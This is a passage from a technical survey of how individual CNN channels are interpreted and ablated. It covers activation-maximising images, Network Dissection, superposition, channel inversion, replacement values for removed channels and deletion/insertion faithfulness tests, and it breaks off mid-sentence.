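The simplest way to find out what a channel stands for is to collect the pictures that activate it most, as Zeiler and Fergus did. Some channels are easy to name. *Curve Detectors* describes a family of channels in layer 3b of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). Each responds most to curves of one orientation, and less and less as the curve turns away from it, whatever the curve's brightness, texture or colour. Together they cover all orientations.

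Other channels are easy to misname. Channel 55 of InceptionV1's layer 4e responds strongly to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and it became the standard example of a channel with two unrelated meanings. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who helped make the example famous, now thinks the channel detects V shapes. According to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, fox faces, jets of flame and V-shaped sprays from fireboats also activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces lower its value. Someone who looked only at the few photographs that activate it most could easily miss the shape they share.

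The top photographs also leave out weak activations. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) describes a neuron in a language model that activates strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and steam engines. In CHIP, pooling counts weak activity across a whole picture as much as one strong peak, so a large part of a channel's contribution may come from content that the top photographs don't show.

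Feature inversion constructs a picture instead of selecting one. It adjusts the pixels of an artificial image until the image excites a layer in much the same way as a given photograph does, usually with some constraint to keep the result looking natural. Fong and colleagues used it to show what their channel masks had kept. If *A*(*x*) is the stack of channels for photograph *x*, and *m<sub>a\*</sub>* is the smallest sufficient mask, they look for the image

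$$x^* = \arg\max_{x'}\; \big(m_{a^*}\odot A(x)\big)\cdot A(x')$$

The dot means multiplying matching values and adding the products. Comparing the result with an inversion made without the mask shows which visual features remain when only the selected channels count.

This objective does not penalize activation in channels that the mask removes. Suppose there are two channels and the mask keeps only the first, so the target is (4, 0). An image with activations of (4, 0) scores 16, and one with (8, 5) scores 32. The second image scores higher even though it strongly activates the removed channel, whereas an objective based on squared distance would favor the first. A pattern in the inverted picture may therefore be unrelated to the selected channels.

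Artificial images can also make a channel seem to detect something it doesn't. 高 reports that the images researchers generated for InceptionV1's V-shape channel contained traces of whiskers and fur, because the training set has so many cats and dogs. These traces made the channel look like an animal detector.

### Matching channels to labelled concepts

Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues published in 2017, replaces the human eye with a fixed procedure. It uses 63,305 pictures in which people have labelled 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. For each channel, it works as follows:

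1. Run all the pictures through the network and find the threshold that only 0.5% of the channel's values exceed.
2. For each picture, enlarge the channel to the size of the picture and mark the positions above the threshold. This gives a mask *M<sub>k</sub>*(*x*).
3. Compare the masks with the labelled region *L<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) of every concept, over all pictures with labels of that kind:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

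The channel gets the name of the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04. Suppose a channel's masks cover 1,000 pixels in total, the label "fur" covers 10,000, and the two overlap in 600. The IoU is then 600/10,400, or 0.058, so the channel counts as a fur detector, although 40% of its mask lies elsewhere and it misses 94% of the fur. The threshold has to be this low because the masks are so small. For a concept that covers a tenth of all pixels, even a perfect detector would reach only about 0.05.

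When Bau and colleagues rotated a layer's channels into random mixtures, far fewer of the mixtures matched a concept, although the rotation preserved the layer's information. So individual channels are better candidates for names than random mixtures are. But the procedure can only assign names from its list of concepts. If the list doesn't include V shapes, the procedure will label a channel that responds to them as a poor detector of cats or cars, or leave it unlabeled.

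A channel can match a concept such as fur without affecting any class score. To claim that fur matters to the class "Pomeranian", one needs both the match and an importance score for the channel.

### Concepts spread over several channels

Network Dissection tests one channel at a time, so it can't find a concept that takes several channels to detect. In *Net2Vec* (2018), Fong and Vedaldi learned a weight for every channel and concept to see how much combinations improve on single channels. Their predicted mask for a concept is

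$$M(x;w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf{1}\big(A_k(x) > T_k\big)\Big)$$

where *T<sub>k</sub>* is the channel's threshold and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights *w* until the mask fits the labelled regions. Most concepts needed several channels, and many channels helped to detect several concepts.

This result has two possible explanations, which people often confuse. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, in which one unit responds to several concepts, from superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units. Suppose fur adds (2, 1) to a layer's two channels and wheels add (1, 2). Both channels are polysemantic, but their activations still determine how much of each concept is present. For example, activations of (4, 5) can only come from one unit of fur and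 two of wheels. Now let grass add (1, 1). Activations of (3, 3) could then mean one unit each of fur and wheels or three units of grass, and only knowing that few concepts occur at once could help to decide between them. A change of axes is enough to recover the concepts in the first case but not in the second, which is superposition.

Information about a class can be spread across many channels. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Kaixiang Shu trained new linear classifiers for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 on small subsets of ConvNeXt-Base's last-layer channels. Accuracy was 88.2% with all the channels and still averaged 80.7% with a random 2% of them, about 20 channels. Almost any set of that size therefore contains evidence about most of the classes. This makes it unlikely that each channel represents only one class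 or object, though it doesn't show that the original network uses such small sets, because the classifiers were new.

### The whole scene in one channel

Shu goes further and argues that each deep channel retains the whole scene. The evidence comes from a new inversion method, which sends one channel's activations for a photograph backward through the trained network's derivatives to the pixels. Raw derivatives produce a noisy picture, so Shu adds small correctors between the network's main stages. Each corrector rescales every incoming grid of numbers to a standard mean and spread, then applies a scale and offset. Training adjusts only these scales and offsets, until the inversions of all channels, weighted by how active each channel is, add up to the original photograph.

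The inversions of single deep channels differed in texture, colour and emphasis, but they all retained the overall scene. Shu writes the inversion *V<sub>i</sub>* of channel *i* as a shared scene *B* with a coefficient *C<sub>i</sub>*, plus a remainder δ<sub>*i*</sub> specific to the channel. Adding up the inversions with the classifier's weights for class *c* then gives

$$\sum_i w_i^c V_i = B\sum_i w_i^c C_i + \sum_i w_i^c\,\delta_i$$

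If the weighted coefficients in the first sum add up to zero, only the remainders are left. Suppose the shared scene has the value 10 on both the dog and the background. One channel's inversion is 11 on the dog and 10 on the background, and another's is 9 on the dog and 10 on the background. If energy is the sum of squared values, the dog has 55% of the first inversion's energy and 45% of the second's. With classifier weights of 1 and −1, the weighted sum is 2 on the dog and 0 on the background, so all of its energy is on the dog.

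Shu tested four CNNs (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Base) on photographs of birds and pets. The channels with positive weights and those with negative weights each produced a picture that included the background, with similar shares of energy on the animal. When Shu added the two pictures, the animal's share rose substantially, most of all for ConvNeXt-Base. On average, a single shared pattern accounted for 77.4% of the energy in the channel inversions for birds with ConvNeXt-Base and 95.9% for pets with ResNet-50, well above the controls.

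If this is right, a heatmap that neatly marks the dog is misleading about the channels behind it. None of them needs to detect dogs, since the focus on the dog may come only from their combination. The background could also affect a prediction if the channels' contributions from it don't fully cancel, and a list of the top ten positive channels wouldn't show this.

But the shared scene may partly come from the method. All the inversions for a photograph pass backward through the same network, whose derivatives depend on that photograph. Guided backpropagation has a similar problem, since it produces almost the same picture for a cat and a dog. The correctors also raise faint grids to the same spread as strong ones, which may amplify traces of the background. When Shu added a weak penalty for spread-out inversions, their energy became more concentrated while the reconstructed photographs stayed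 about as good. So the breadth of the inversions depends partly on the correctors' training.

Shu's class pictures also differ from the network's own sum because they leave out each channel's pooled activation, which is multiplied by the classifier weight in the logit. Because of the rescaling, a barely active channel can have an inversion as strong as that of a very active one. So the cancellation in the pictures may not match the cancellation in the logit.

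To connect the inversions with the network's behaviour, Shu removed channels. From one reference photograph of a Birman cat, Shu calculated the share of each channel's inversion energy that fell on the tail, and used this ranking for every Birman picture in the test set. With 70% of the channels gone, the average probability of "Birman" depended on the order of removal:

| Channels removed first | Probability of "Birman" |
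|---|---|
| Most energy on the tail | 0.61 |
| Random (50 repeats) | 0.83 |
| Least energy on the tail | 0.88 |

Notably, a ranking from one photograph worked for other Birmans, but the test covers only one breed, one region and one reference picture. The high-ranking channels may be those that emphasise the cat in general, and repeating the test with the face or a patch of background would have helped to check this. Shu also doesn't compare the ranking with simpler ones, such as classifier weight times activation, or report what happened to other breeds. The cancellation may not extend beyond CNNs, since in a vision transformer the full sum did not concentrate on the animal more than both of its parts did.

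### The case for readable channels

Cammarata's essay argues the opposite, that most units can be interpreted on their own. Much of it concerns language models, but its first example is a CNN. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features, without changing its size or training data. The share of last-layer channels that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to between 99% and 100%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes also remained largely interpretable, though channels in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of a type of car.

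According to 高, Cammarata also cut layer 3b from 480 channels to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten channels were still interpretable, and one of them replaced ten curve detectors with different orientations. If networks combine unrelated concepts when they have too few channels, these ten should have been hard to interpret.

These results weaken the case that superposition is inevitable in CNNs, but they don't show that VGG16's channels are readable. The original InceptionV1 architecture still produced messy deep layers when Cammarata retrained it, and VGG16 dates from the same year. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to the news site newsroomamerica.com (2026).

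An earlier study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), reports more than 120,000 human responses to 767 units from nine vision models. Larger models, larger datasets, newer architectures and different training methods did not make the units easier to interpret. The two findings may be compatible, since the nine models did not include Cammarata's and the volunteers did not have Cammarata's newer tools.

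For language models, the evidence for neurons is broader. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the learned features built to replace them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describe neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. But a sparse explanation can still involve many neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models needed to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token (a word or piece of a word) rose about twentyfold.

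Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, suggest naming neurons by what they contribute to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it made the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

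In some CNNs, a channel in the last convolutional layer can be described well by the classes it supports. In a network built for CAM, a channel adds its pooled activation to each class's logit, multiplied by a fixed weight for that class, so its contributions to the 1,000 classes have the same proportions in every picture. A channel with positive weights for all the dog breeds and negative weights for vehicles is evidence for dogs, whatever visual pattern activates it. For VGG16, one could try reading down a channel's column in CHIP's table in the same way, although CHIP's penalty affects classes unequally.

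The idea is harder to apply in earlier layers. Shone and Dunlap can compare neurons at different depths because they all add to one running sum, and a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. VGG16 has no such sum. The effect of a channel in its third layer depends on all the later layers and on where in the image the channel is active, so the 1% figure can't be carried over to CNN channels.

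### Learned directions in place of channels

If single channels turn out to be unreadable, one can look for readable combinations. Dictionary learning approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few recurring patterns, each a fixed mixture of channels. With *a* for the activations of all channels, *d<sub>j</sub>* for pattern *j*, also called a direction, *z<sub>j</sub>* for its strength and *r* for whatever is left over,

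$$a = \sum_j z_j d_j + r$$

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people recognise such directions more easily than channels. They took 80 channels each from ResNet50 and VGG16. For each channel, they collected the 300 photographs that activated it most, learned ten directions from its layer's activations, and picked the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a channel or direction and nine for contrast, and had to say which of two new photographs belonged with the first nine.

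In 16,835 responses from 481 people, directions were consistently easier to recognise than channels, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. The comparison somewhat favours directions, because each was the most prominent of ten candidates for its set of photographs, while the channels were not selected this way. Still, the responses are direct evidence about VGG16, the network for which CHIP's weights are best known.

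Colin and colleagues also measured how widely each direction spreads over a layer's *p* channels:

$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p}-\lVert d\rVert_1/\lVert d\rVert_2}{\sqrt{p}-1}$$

With four channels, the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. ResNet50's directions were more spread out across channels than VGG16's, which the researchers interpret as more superposition. A low score can also mean that the patterns don't line up with the channels, as with fur and wheels in the two-channel example. People found ResNet50 more interpretable than VGG16 when they judged directions, but a comparison of single channels had not shown this difference.

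Sparse autoencoders are another way to learn directions. They are small networks that reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that applying them to InceptionV1 revealed curve detectors for orientations that no single channel covered and split some polysemantic channels into simpler features. Cammarata disputes how much they help. According to 高, Cammarata found that the autoencoders' features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, and suspects that some of the features are artefacts of the tool.

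Directions can change the importance scores themselves. Take the two channels again, with fur adding (2, 1) and wheels adding (1, 2), and let the classifier weights for "Pomeranian" be 2 and −1. In a photograph with one unit of wheels and no fur, the first channel contributes 2 and the second −2. Both look important, yet wheels have no effect on the logit. One unit of fur contributes 4 through the first channel and −1 through the second, 3 in total. In general, if only a linear layer follows, the logit is

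$$S_c = \sum_j z_j\,(w^c\cdot d_j) + w^c\cdot r$$

so direction *j* has the weight *w<sup>c</sup>* · *d<sub>j</sub>* for the class. In a network like VGG16, one has to estimate the effect by perturbation. Closing a direction means subtracting *z<sub>j</sub>d<sub>j</sub>*, which changes every channel the pattern uses at once. CHIP's regression could use the strengths *z<sub>j</sub>* in place of the pooled activations without other changes to its form.

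The new scores would depend on the dictionary as well as the network. A dictionary with 20 patterns may split "fur" into two, each with about half the contribution. A dictionary learned from one class's photographs can't be used to compare classes, so a table like CHIP's would need a single dictionary for all the classes. The remainder *r* also needs its own gate, because the network may rely on something the dictionary left out.

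CRAFT, the method that Colin and colleagues used to learn their directions, came with a perturbation score when Fel and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It multiplies the strengths *z<sub>j</sub>* by random numbers *m<sub>j</sub>*, runs the rest of the network and records how much the class score *Y* varies. The importance of a direction is its total Sobol index, the average variance that remains when all the other multipliers are fixed, as a share of the whole:

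$$T_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid m_{-j})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Backup patterns remain a problem. Suppose either of two directions, A and B, is enough for a score of 1, and a separate fair coin sets each direction's multiplier to 0 or 1. The score is 1 in three of the four cases, so its variance is 3/16. A affects the score only when B's multiplier is 0, and the variance is then 1/4. Averaging over both values of B's multiplier gives 1/8, so A's index is 1/8 divided by 3/16, or 2/3, and B's is the same. The indices are also 2/3 each if the network needs both directions, but 1/2 each if their effects add up. Indices that sum to more than 1 therefore show that the directions interact, but not whether they back each other up or work only together.

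## How much depends on what replaces a removed channel?

Removing a channel means replacing its value with another, which the later layers then use to compute a score. CHIP and Ablation-CAM use zero, while Neuron Shapley uses the channel's average. If no real photograph would produce the resulting network state, the score may fall for reasons unrelated to the information the channel carried. The same problem is easier to see with pixels.

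### Masks that exploit the network

Fong and Vedaldi searched for the smallest region to remove from an image. When they didn't constrain the mask's shape, the search often succeeded without removing the object. In a photograph of a cup, the mask added fine swirls along the rim. In another photograph, it left a pole intact and added sharp artefacts to the sky. Such masks expose weaknesses of the network but don't show what it relies on in ordinary photographs.

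Part of the remedy was to blur the removed region, since a constant colour or random noise more easily creates sharp contrasts that upset the network. Fong and Vedaldi also learned the mask on a coarse grid of 28 by 28 and enlarged it, and they changed the objective to

$$\lambda_1\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\sum_u \lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert^{\beta} + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x_0(\cdot-\tau);\,m))\big]$$

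The second term penalises differences between neighbouring mask values. With β = 3, the value they used, one jump from 0 to 1 gives a penalty of 1, while two steps of 0.5 give a total of only 0.25, so gradual edges are penalised less. The third term averages the class score over small random shifts τ of the picture, which makes it harder for a mask to depend on exact pixel positions.

The replacement value also affects tests of finished heatmaps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) removed patches from breast MRI scans in the order given by each heatmap and measured a vision transformer's average confidence during the removal, where lower is better. When the patches were painted black, with a value ten standard deviations below the mean, six kinds of heatmap scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order scored 0.355. When the patches were instead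 cut out of the transformer's computation, the heatmaps scored between 0.336 and 0.417, and the random order scored 0.512. The same two methods scored best in both tests, but only the second test clearly showed that all six were better than chance.

Channel gates avoid part of this problem. A gate multiplies a whole channel by one number, so it can't create patterns such as swirls, and CHIP sets its gates at random instead of searching for settings that disrupt the network. But a closed gate still replaces the channel with zero, which is a normal value for some channels but not others.

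### When zero is normal

After a ReLU, zero is the lowest possible value and often a common one. *Network Trimming* (2016) found 631 neurons in VGG16 that output zero more than 90% of the time. But closing a channel sets all of its positions to zero at once, which may be unusual. For example, a 14 by 14 channel that is zero at 90% of its positions still has about 20 active ones.

Suppose a channel's pooled activation has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 over all photographs, so zero is ten standard deviations below the mean. If the channel adds its pooled activation directly to a logit and has the value 5.6 in one photograph, replacing that value with zero lowers the logit by 5.6. Replacing it with the mean lowers the logit by 0.6, and replacing it with the value from another photograph, say 4.7, lowers it by 0.9.

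Averaged over many photographs, the squared change in the logit is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-c)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (\mu-c)^2 \quad\text{for a constant } c, \qquad 2\sigma^2 \quad\text{for another photograph's value}$$

where *a* is the pooled activation, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For comparison, take a sparse channel that is 0 in nine photographs out of ten and 5 in the tenth, so that its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation 1.5.

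| Replacement value | Squared change, always-active channel | Squared change, sparse channel |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 25.25 | 2.5 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Another photograph's value | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Replacing a removed channel with zero makes the always-active channel look ten times as important as the sparse one. Either of the other two replacements reverses the ranking, making the sparse channel look nine times as important as the always-active one.

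The always-active channel acts mostly as a constant. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) shows that fixing a unit at a value *c* is equivalent to deleting it and adding *c* times its outgoing weights to the next layer's biases. Replacing the channel with 5 therefore removes only the variation between photographs, while replacing it with zero also removes the constant. Zero is the right choice for predicting the effect of deleting the channel without adjusting the biases, but it exaggerates how much information the channel gives the network about a particular photograph.

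Batch normalisation can make zero more extreme. It subtracts the channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and multiplies by a learned factor. If the always-active channel enters as zero, it becomes −10 before the multiplication. With no offset and a factor of 1, a following ReLU turns this into an ordinary zero, but a factor of −1 makes it +10, which passes through the ReLU even though real photographs would seldom produce more than 2.

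Using the mean also has drawbacks. The sparse channel never takes its mean value of 0.5. The result also depends on which photographs are averaged. Suppose a fur channel has a mean of 5 in photographs of Pomeranians and is close to zero in most others. Replacing it with the Pomeranian mean hardly changes the score for Pomeranians, so fur appears not to matter. Replacing it with the mean over all classes removes almost the whole contribution, much as zero does. Using the Pomeranian mean shows what distinguishes one Pomeranian photograph from another, while using the mean over all classes shows what distinguishes Pomeranians from other things. The latter is relevant to CHIP's class weights, which is an argument for using zero as long as the channel is normally close to zero for other classes.

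### Comparing replacement values

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage: deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which adds false information by making the input look like a different one or by contradicting information from other components. To reduce spoofing, they use gradient descent to find the constant replacement that keeps the model's outputs closest to the original ones.

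One comparison of replacement values used GPT-2-small, a language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". The reference value for each component came from the same sentence with different names, which removes the names but leaves most of the other information in place. The table shows how closely the ranking of components under each replacement agrees with the reference ranking. The last column gives the damage from the optimised constant as a share of the damage from each replacement, for the median component.

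| Replacement value | Rank correlation with reference | Optimised constant's share of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Another sentence's value | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimised constant | 0.907 | 100% |

Replacing the median component with zero did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the optimised constant, and it changed the ranking considerably. The optimised constant does the least damage by definition, so the rank correlations are better evidence in its favour than the last column. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also reports that replacing removed components with zero is harsher than replacing them with the mean, and that it required keeping more components to preserve performance.

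These results do not carry over directly to CNNs. In CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that setting channels to their means reduced accuracy significantly more than setting them to zero. If the rest of the network were linear, the mean would give the smallest squared error in the logits, so the cause must involve the non-linear layers or the use of accuracy as the measure. Setting many sparse channels to their means may make them all slightly active at once, which would give later layers weak evidence for many features.

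The shape of the activation function also matters. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) removed units from a small convolutional network by replacing their outputs with their means. This increased the loss up to seven times as much with tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, as with ReLU. If a tanh unit's output is usually near either −1 or 1, its mean lies between them, at a value the unit rarely outputs.

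In some networks, the choice of replacement makes little difference. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, replaced random halves of the attention neurons in a vision transformer. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 48.7% with either zero or the neuron's mean, and to 47.7% with the neuron's most common value. Most of the attention neurons they examined had values centred on zero, so the three replacements were nearly the same. Values taken from pictures of random pixels lowered accuracy further, to 39.3%, so a value from another picture is a natural replacement only if that picture is itself natural.

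Even a replacement value taken from a real photograph can form an unnatural combination with the values of other channels. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose all real activations of two channels lie within a circle of radius 1 around their average, with one picture at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Combining the first picture's first value with the second picture's second value gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle, although each value occurs naturally.

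Grant and colleagues point out that such a state can be harmless. If the next layer uses only the difference between two channels, raising both by 3 changes nothing, however unusual the new values are. The change is harmful when it activates pathways that are inactive on real inputs, as in Khakzar and colleagues' example of dead units.

One can check how unusual an altered state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score language models' answers, measures the distance

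$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

where *a* is now the vector of altered activations, μ their normal mean and Σ their covariance. For a single channel, *D* is the number of standard deviations from the mean, so zero has a distance of 10 in the always-active channel. The library flags anything above 2 by default. That threshold wouldn't work for all 512 pooled activations of a VGG16 layer together. If they followed a normal distribution, a typical real photograph would have a distance of about 23, the square root of 512.

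### Half the layer closed

On average, CHIP closes half of a layer's channels in each run. With 256 of 512 channels set to zero, the next layer receives roughly half of its usual input, while its biases stay the same. Choosing a better constant than zero for each channel separately might not help, because the best value for one channel depends on which others are closed.

Asiaee ran into this problem with a small CNN trained on CIFAR-10. The reduced network performed badly when Asiaee fitted the best constant for each unit separately and then used the constants together. Asiaee tested it by exchanging the remaining units' activations between pictures and checking whether the reduced network still predicted the same class as the original. With a quarter of the units replaced, agreement was 72.0% even after the constants were refitted jointly, about the same as for units chosen at random. A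 method based on simple means reached 85.8%, but it also chose different units to replace.

CHIP's remedy is the proximity weight *h*, which counts runs with few closed gates more heavily. The cost is that most runs then contribute very little. A standard measure of this cost is the effective number of runs, the number of equally weighted runs that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_n h_n\big)^2}{\sum_n h_n^2}$$

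A run with *k* closed gates has weight *e*<sup>−*k*/σ²</sup>, where σ is now the width of CHIP's kernel. Every *k* from 0 to 512 is equally likely. The table applies the formula to a class with 1,300 photographs and 100 runs per photograph. It omits the weighting by class probability, which lowers the effective number of runs further. The last column multiplies the effective number of runs by the weighted share of runs in which a given channel is closed, so it is only a rough guide.

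| σ² | Average gates closed, after weighting | Effective runs per 100 | Effective runs for the class | Of these, a given channel closed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 256 | 100 | 130,000 | 65,000 |
| 100 | 96 | 39 | 50,000 | 9,400 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 3.9 | 5,100 | 94 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 550 | 0.6 |

With σ² = 100, the regression has plenty of data, but an average run still has almost a fifth of the layer's channels closed. With σ² = 10, the network stays close to its normal state, but 96% of the computation is wasted. With σ² = 1, there is less than one effective run with a given channel closed, so the data provide almost no information about the effect of closing it. Cui and colleagues don't report σ, so it is unclear where CHIP's published weights fall among these cases.

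Sampling can stay close to the original network without wasting runs. Tan and colleagues show that LIME can draw its samples near the original picture and then weight them all equally. In their version, each patch stays in the picture with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−1/σ²</sup>). With enough samples and a rescaled penalty, the explanation is the same as LIME's. The explanation became stable after 200 to 400 samples. For CHIP, the equivalent would be to draw the number of closed gates *k* with probability proportional to *e*<sup>−*k*/σ²</sup> and then choose the gates at random. With σ² = 10, all 100 runs per photograph would then count fully instead of about four.

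Weighting and better sampling don't make zero a more natural value, and they treat all closed gates alike. A kernel based on a distance such as *D* would account for how far closing each gate moves the network from its normal state.

### Training the network on perturbed pictures

One can train the network on perturbed inputs instead of making the perturbations more natural. Brocki and Chung (2023) did this for pixels in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*. In half of the training batches, they set random pixels to zero and added black squares of random sizes. Training then includes damage similar to that in the later tests, so a drop in the network's score is more likely to come from lost information.

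The tests removed pixels in order of importance, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and measured the gap between the two score curves. A larger gap is better. On Food101, a collection of food photographs, the gap for integrated gradients rose from 11.6 with ordinary training to 67.7 with the augmentation. The gap barely changed, from 31.2 to 31.3, for a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the picture. That variant had been the best of the nine methods tested, but after the augmentation it scored well below integrated gradients.

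Brocki and Chung attribute the change to the removal of artefacts, which is plausible. But they also recomputed the importance scores on the retrained network, whose gradients may simply be less erratic, so the results can't show how faithful the scores were for the original network. Accuracy was also lower after the augmentation, falling from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101 and from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet.

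Li and Janson argue that explaining a model requires changing only the component under study and keeping every other part fixed. Retraining does not meet this requirement, because a retrained network has different weights and may rely on different evidence.

The objection is even stronger for channels. The obvious counterpart to this augmentation is dropout, which made the classes in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' AlexNet much less dependent on single channels. Training a network to tolerate closed channels therefore changes the dependence that channel importance is supposed to measure. The objection does not apply if the network trained this way is also the one people will use, but then its owner has to accept any loss of accuracy.

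## Which tests show whether a channel explanation is faithful?

CHIP and similar methods rank channels for each class and build heatmaps from that ranking. The ranking and the heatmaps need separate tests. Channels that are equally active at the same positions can swap weights without changing the heatmap, so a correct heatmap can come from a wrong ranking. A heatmap can mark the wrong place even if the channel weights are right, because VGG16's fully connected layers treat positions differently. Most published tests change pixels and score heatmaps, so they provide little evidence about which channels a network used.

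### Closing channels in order

The most direct way to test a ranking is to close channels from the top down and watch how quickly the class score falls. For *n* photographs that played no part in the fit, the channel deletion curve and the channel insertion curve for class *c* are

$$D_c(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_c(x_i;\ \text{top } k \text{ closed}), \qquad I_c(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_c(x_i;\ \text{only top } k \text{ open})$$

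where *p<sub>c</sub>* is the probability of the class. With a good ranking, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early. In the two-channel example used for CHIP, closing the first channel and then the second gives scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.37. The opposite order gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0, which average 0.57. For insertion, the better order averages 0.57 and the worse one 0.37.

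Closing channels in random order is an essential control because closing enough channels damages any network. Inception-v3, for example, failed after losing a random 10% of its filters. Ranking channels by activation alone is another useful control. If CHIP's ranking did no better than this one, the regression would have added nothing.

It helps to draw both the deletion and insertion curves, since channels can be redundant. Suppose either of two fur channels is enough for a score of 1, and a third channel does nothing. Removing one channel at a time gives all three an importance of zero, so the useless channel may be ranked first. If it is, the deletion scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the insertion scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1. With the fur channels first, the deletion scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the insertion scores are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so both curves show that ranking the useless channel first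 is worse.

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) comes close to this test for single images. It ranks filters by conductance, the gradient-based score that Ghorbani and Zou later compared with Shapley values. Closing at most the ten top-ranked filters changed the predicted label for 97 of 100 images. When filters were ranked by internal influence, another gradient-based score, closing the top ten changed the label for only 5 images. This comparison partly serves as a random control, since it shows that closing any ten plausible filters is not enough to change the label.

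The paper also reports a test that sets the outputs of each image's ten highest-conductance filters to zero, one at a time, and compares the drop in the logit with several scores. The drop had a correlation of 0.92 with gradient times activation, 0.79 with conductance and 0.07 with activation alone. Gradient times activation has an advantage in this test because it is the linear estimate of the drop from setting a filter's output to zero. These correlations also miss backups, for the same reason that single removals do.

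### Predicting unseen gate settings

Deletion and insertion curves test only the order of the channels. Weights of 10 and 1 give the same curves as weights of 1.1 and 1. To test the sizes of the weights, one can use the surrogate to predict scores for photographs and gate settings left out of the regression. A common measure of fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (g-\hat g)^2}{\sum (g-\bar g)^2}$$

where *g* is the perturbed network's score, *ĝ* the prediction and *ḡ* the average score. A perfect surrogate has an *R*² of 1, and one that does no better than always predicting the average has an *R*² of 0.

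A high *R*² could be misleading for CHIP. Cui and colleagues vary the number of open gates from almost none to almost all, and the score will usually be high with ten gates closed and near zero with 500 closed. A surrogate that gave every channel the same contribution could predict much of this variation without any information about individual channels. Comparing runs with the same number of closed gates would be fairer, because only the choice of channels differs.

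COAR avoids the problem because it closes a fixed share of the filters. Shah and colleagues also checked whether its results depend on setting filters to zero. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they halved the filters' outputs instead and fitted the regression again. The average correlation between predicted and actual outputs was above 0.75 for most shares of altered filters between 1% and 40%. The weights learned from halving also predicted the effects of setting filters to zero, so in this network the two perturbations give similar estimates of which filters matter.

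### Deleting and inserting pixels

Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, popularised the pixel versions of these curves. Deletion removes pixels from a picture, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest. Insertion adds pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred picture. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the two scores as

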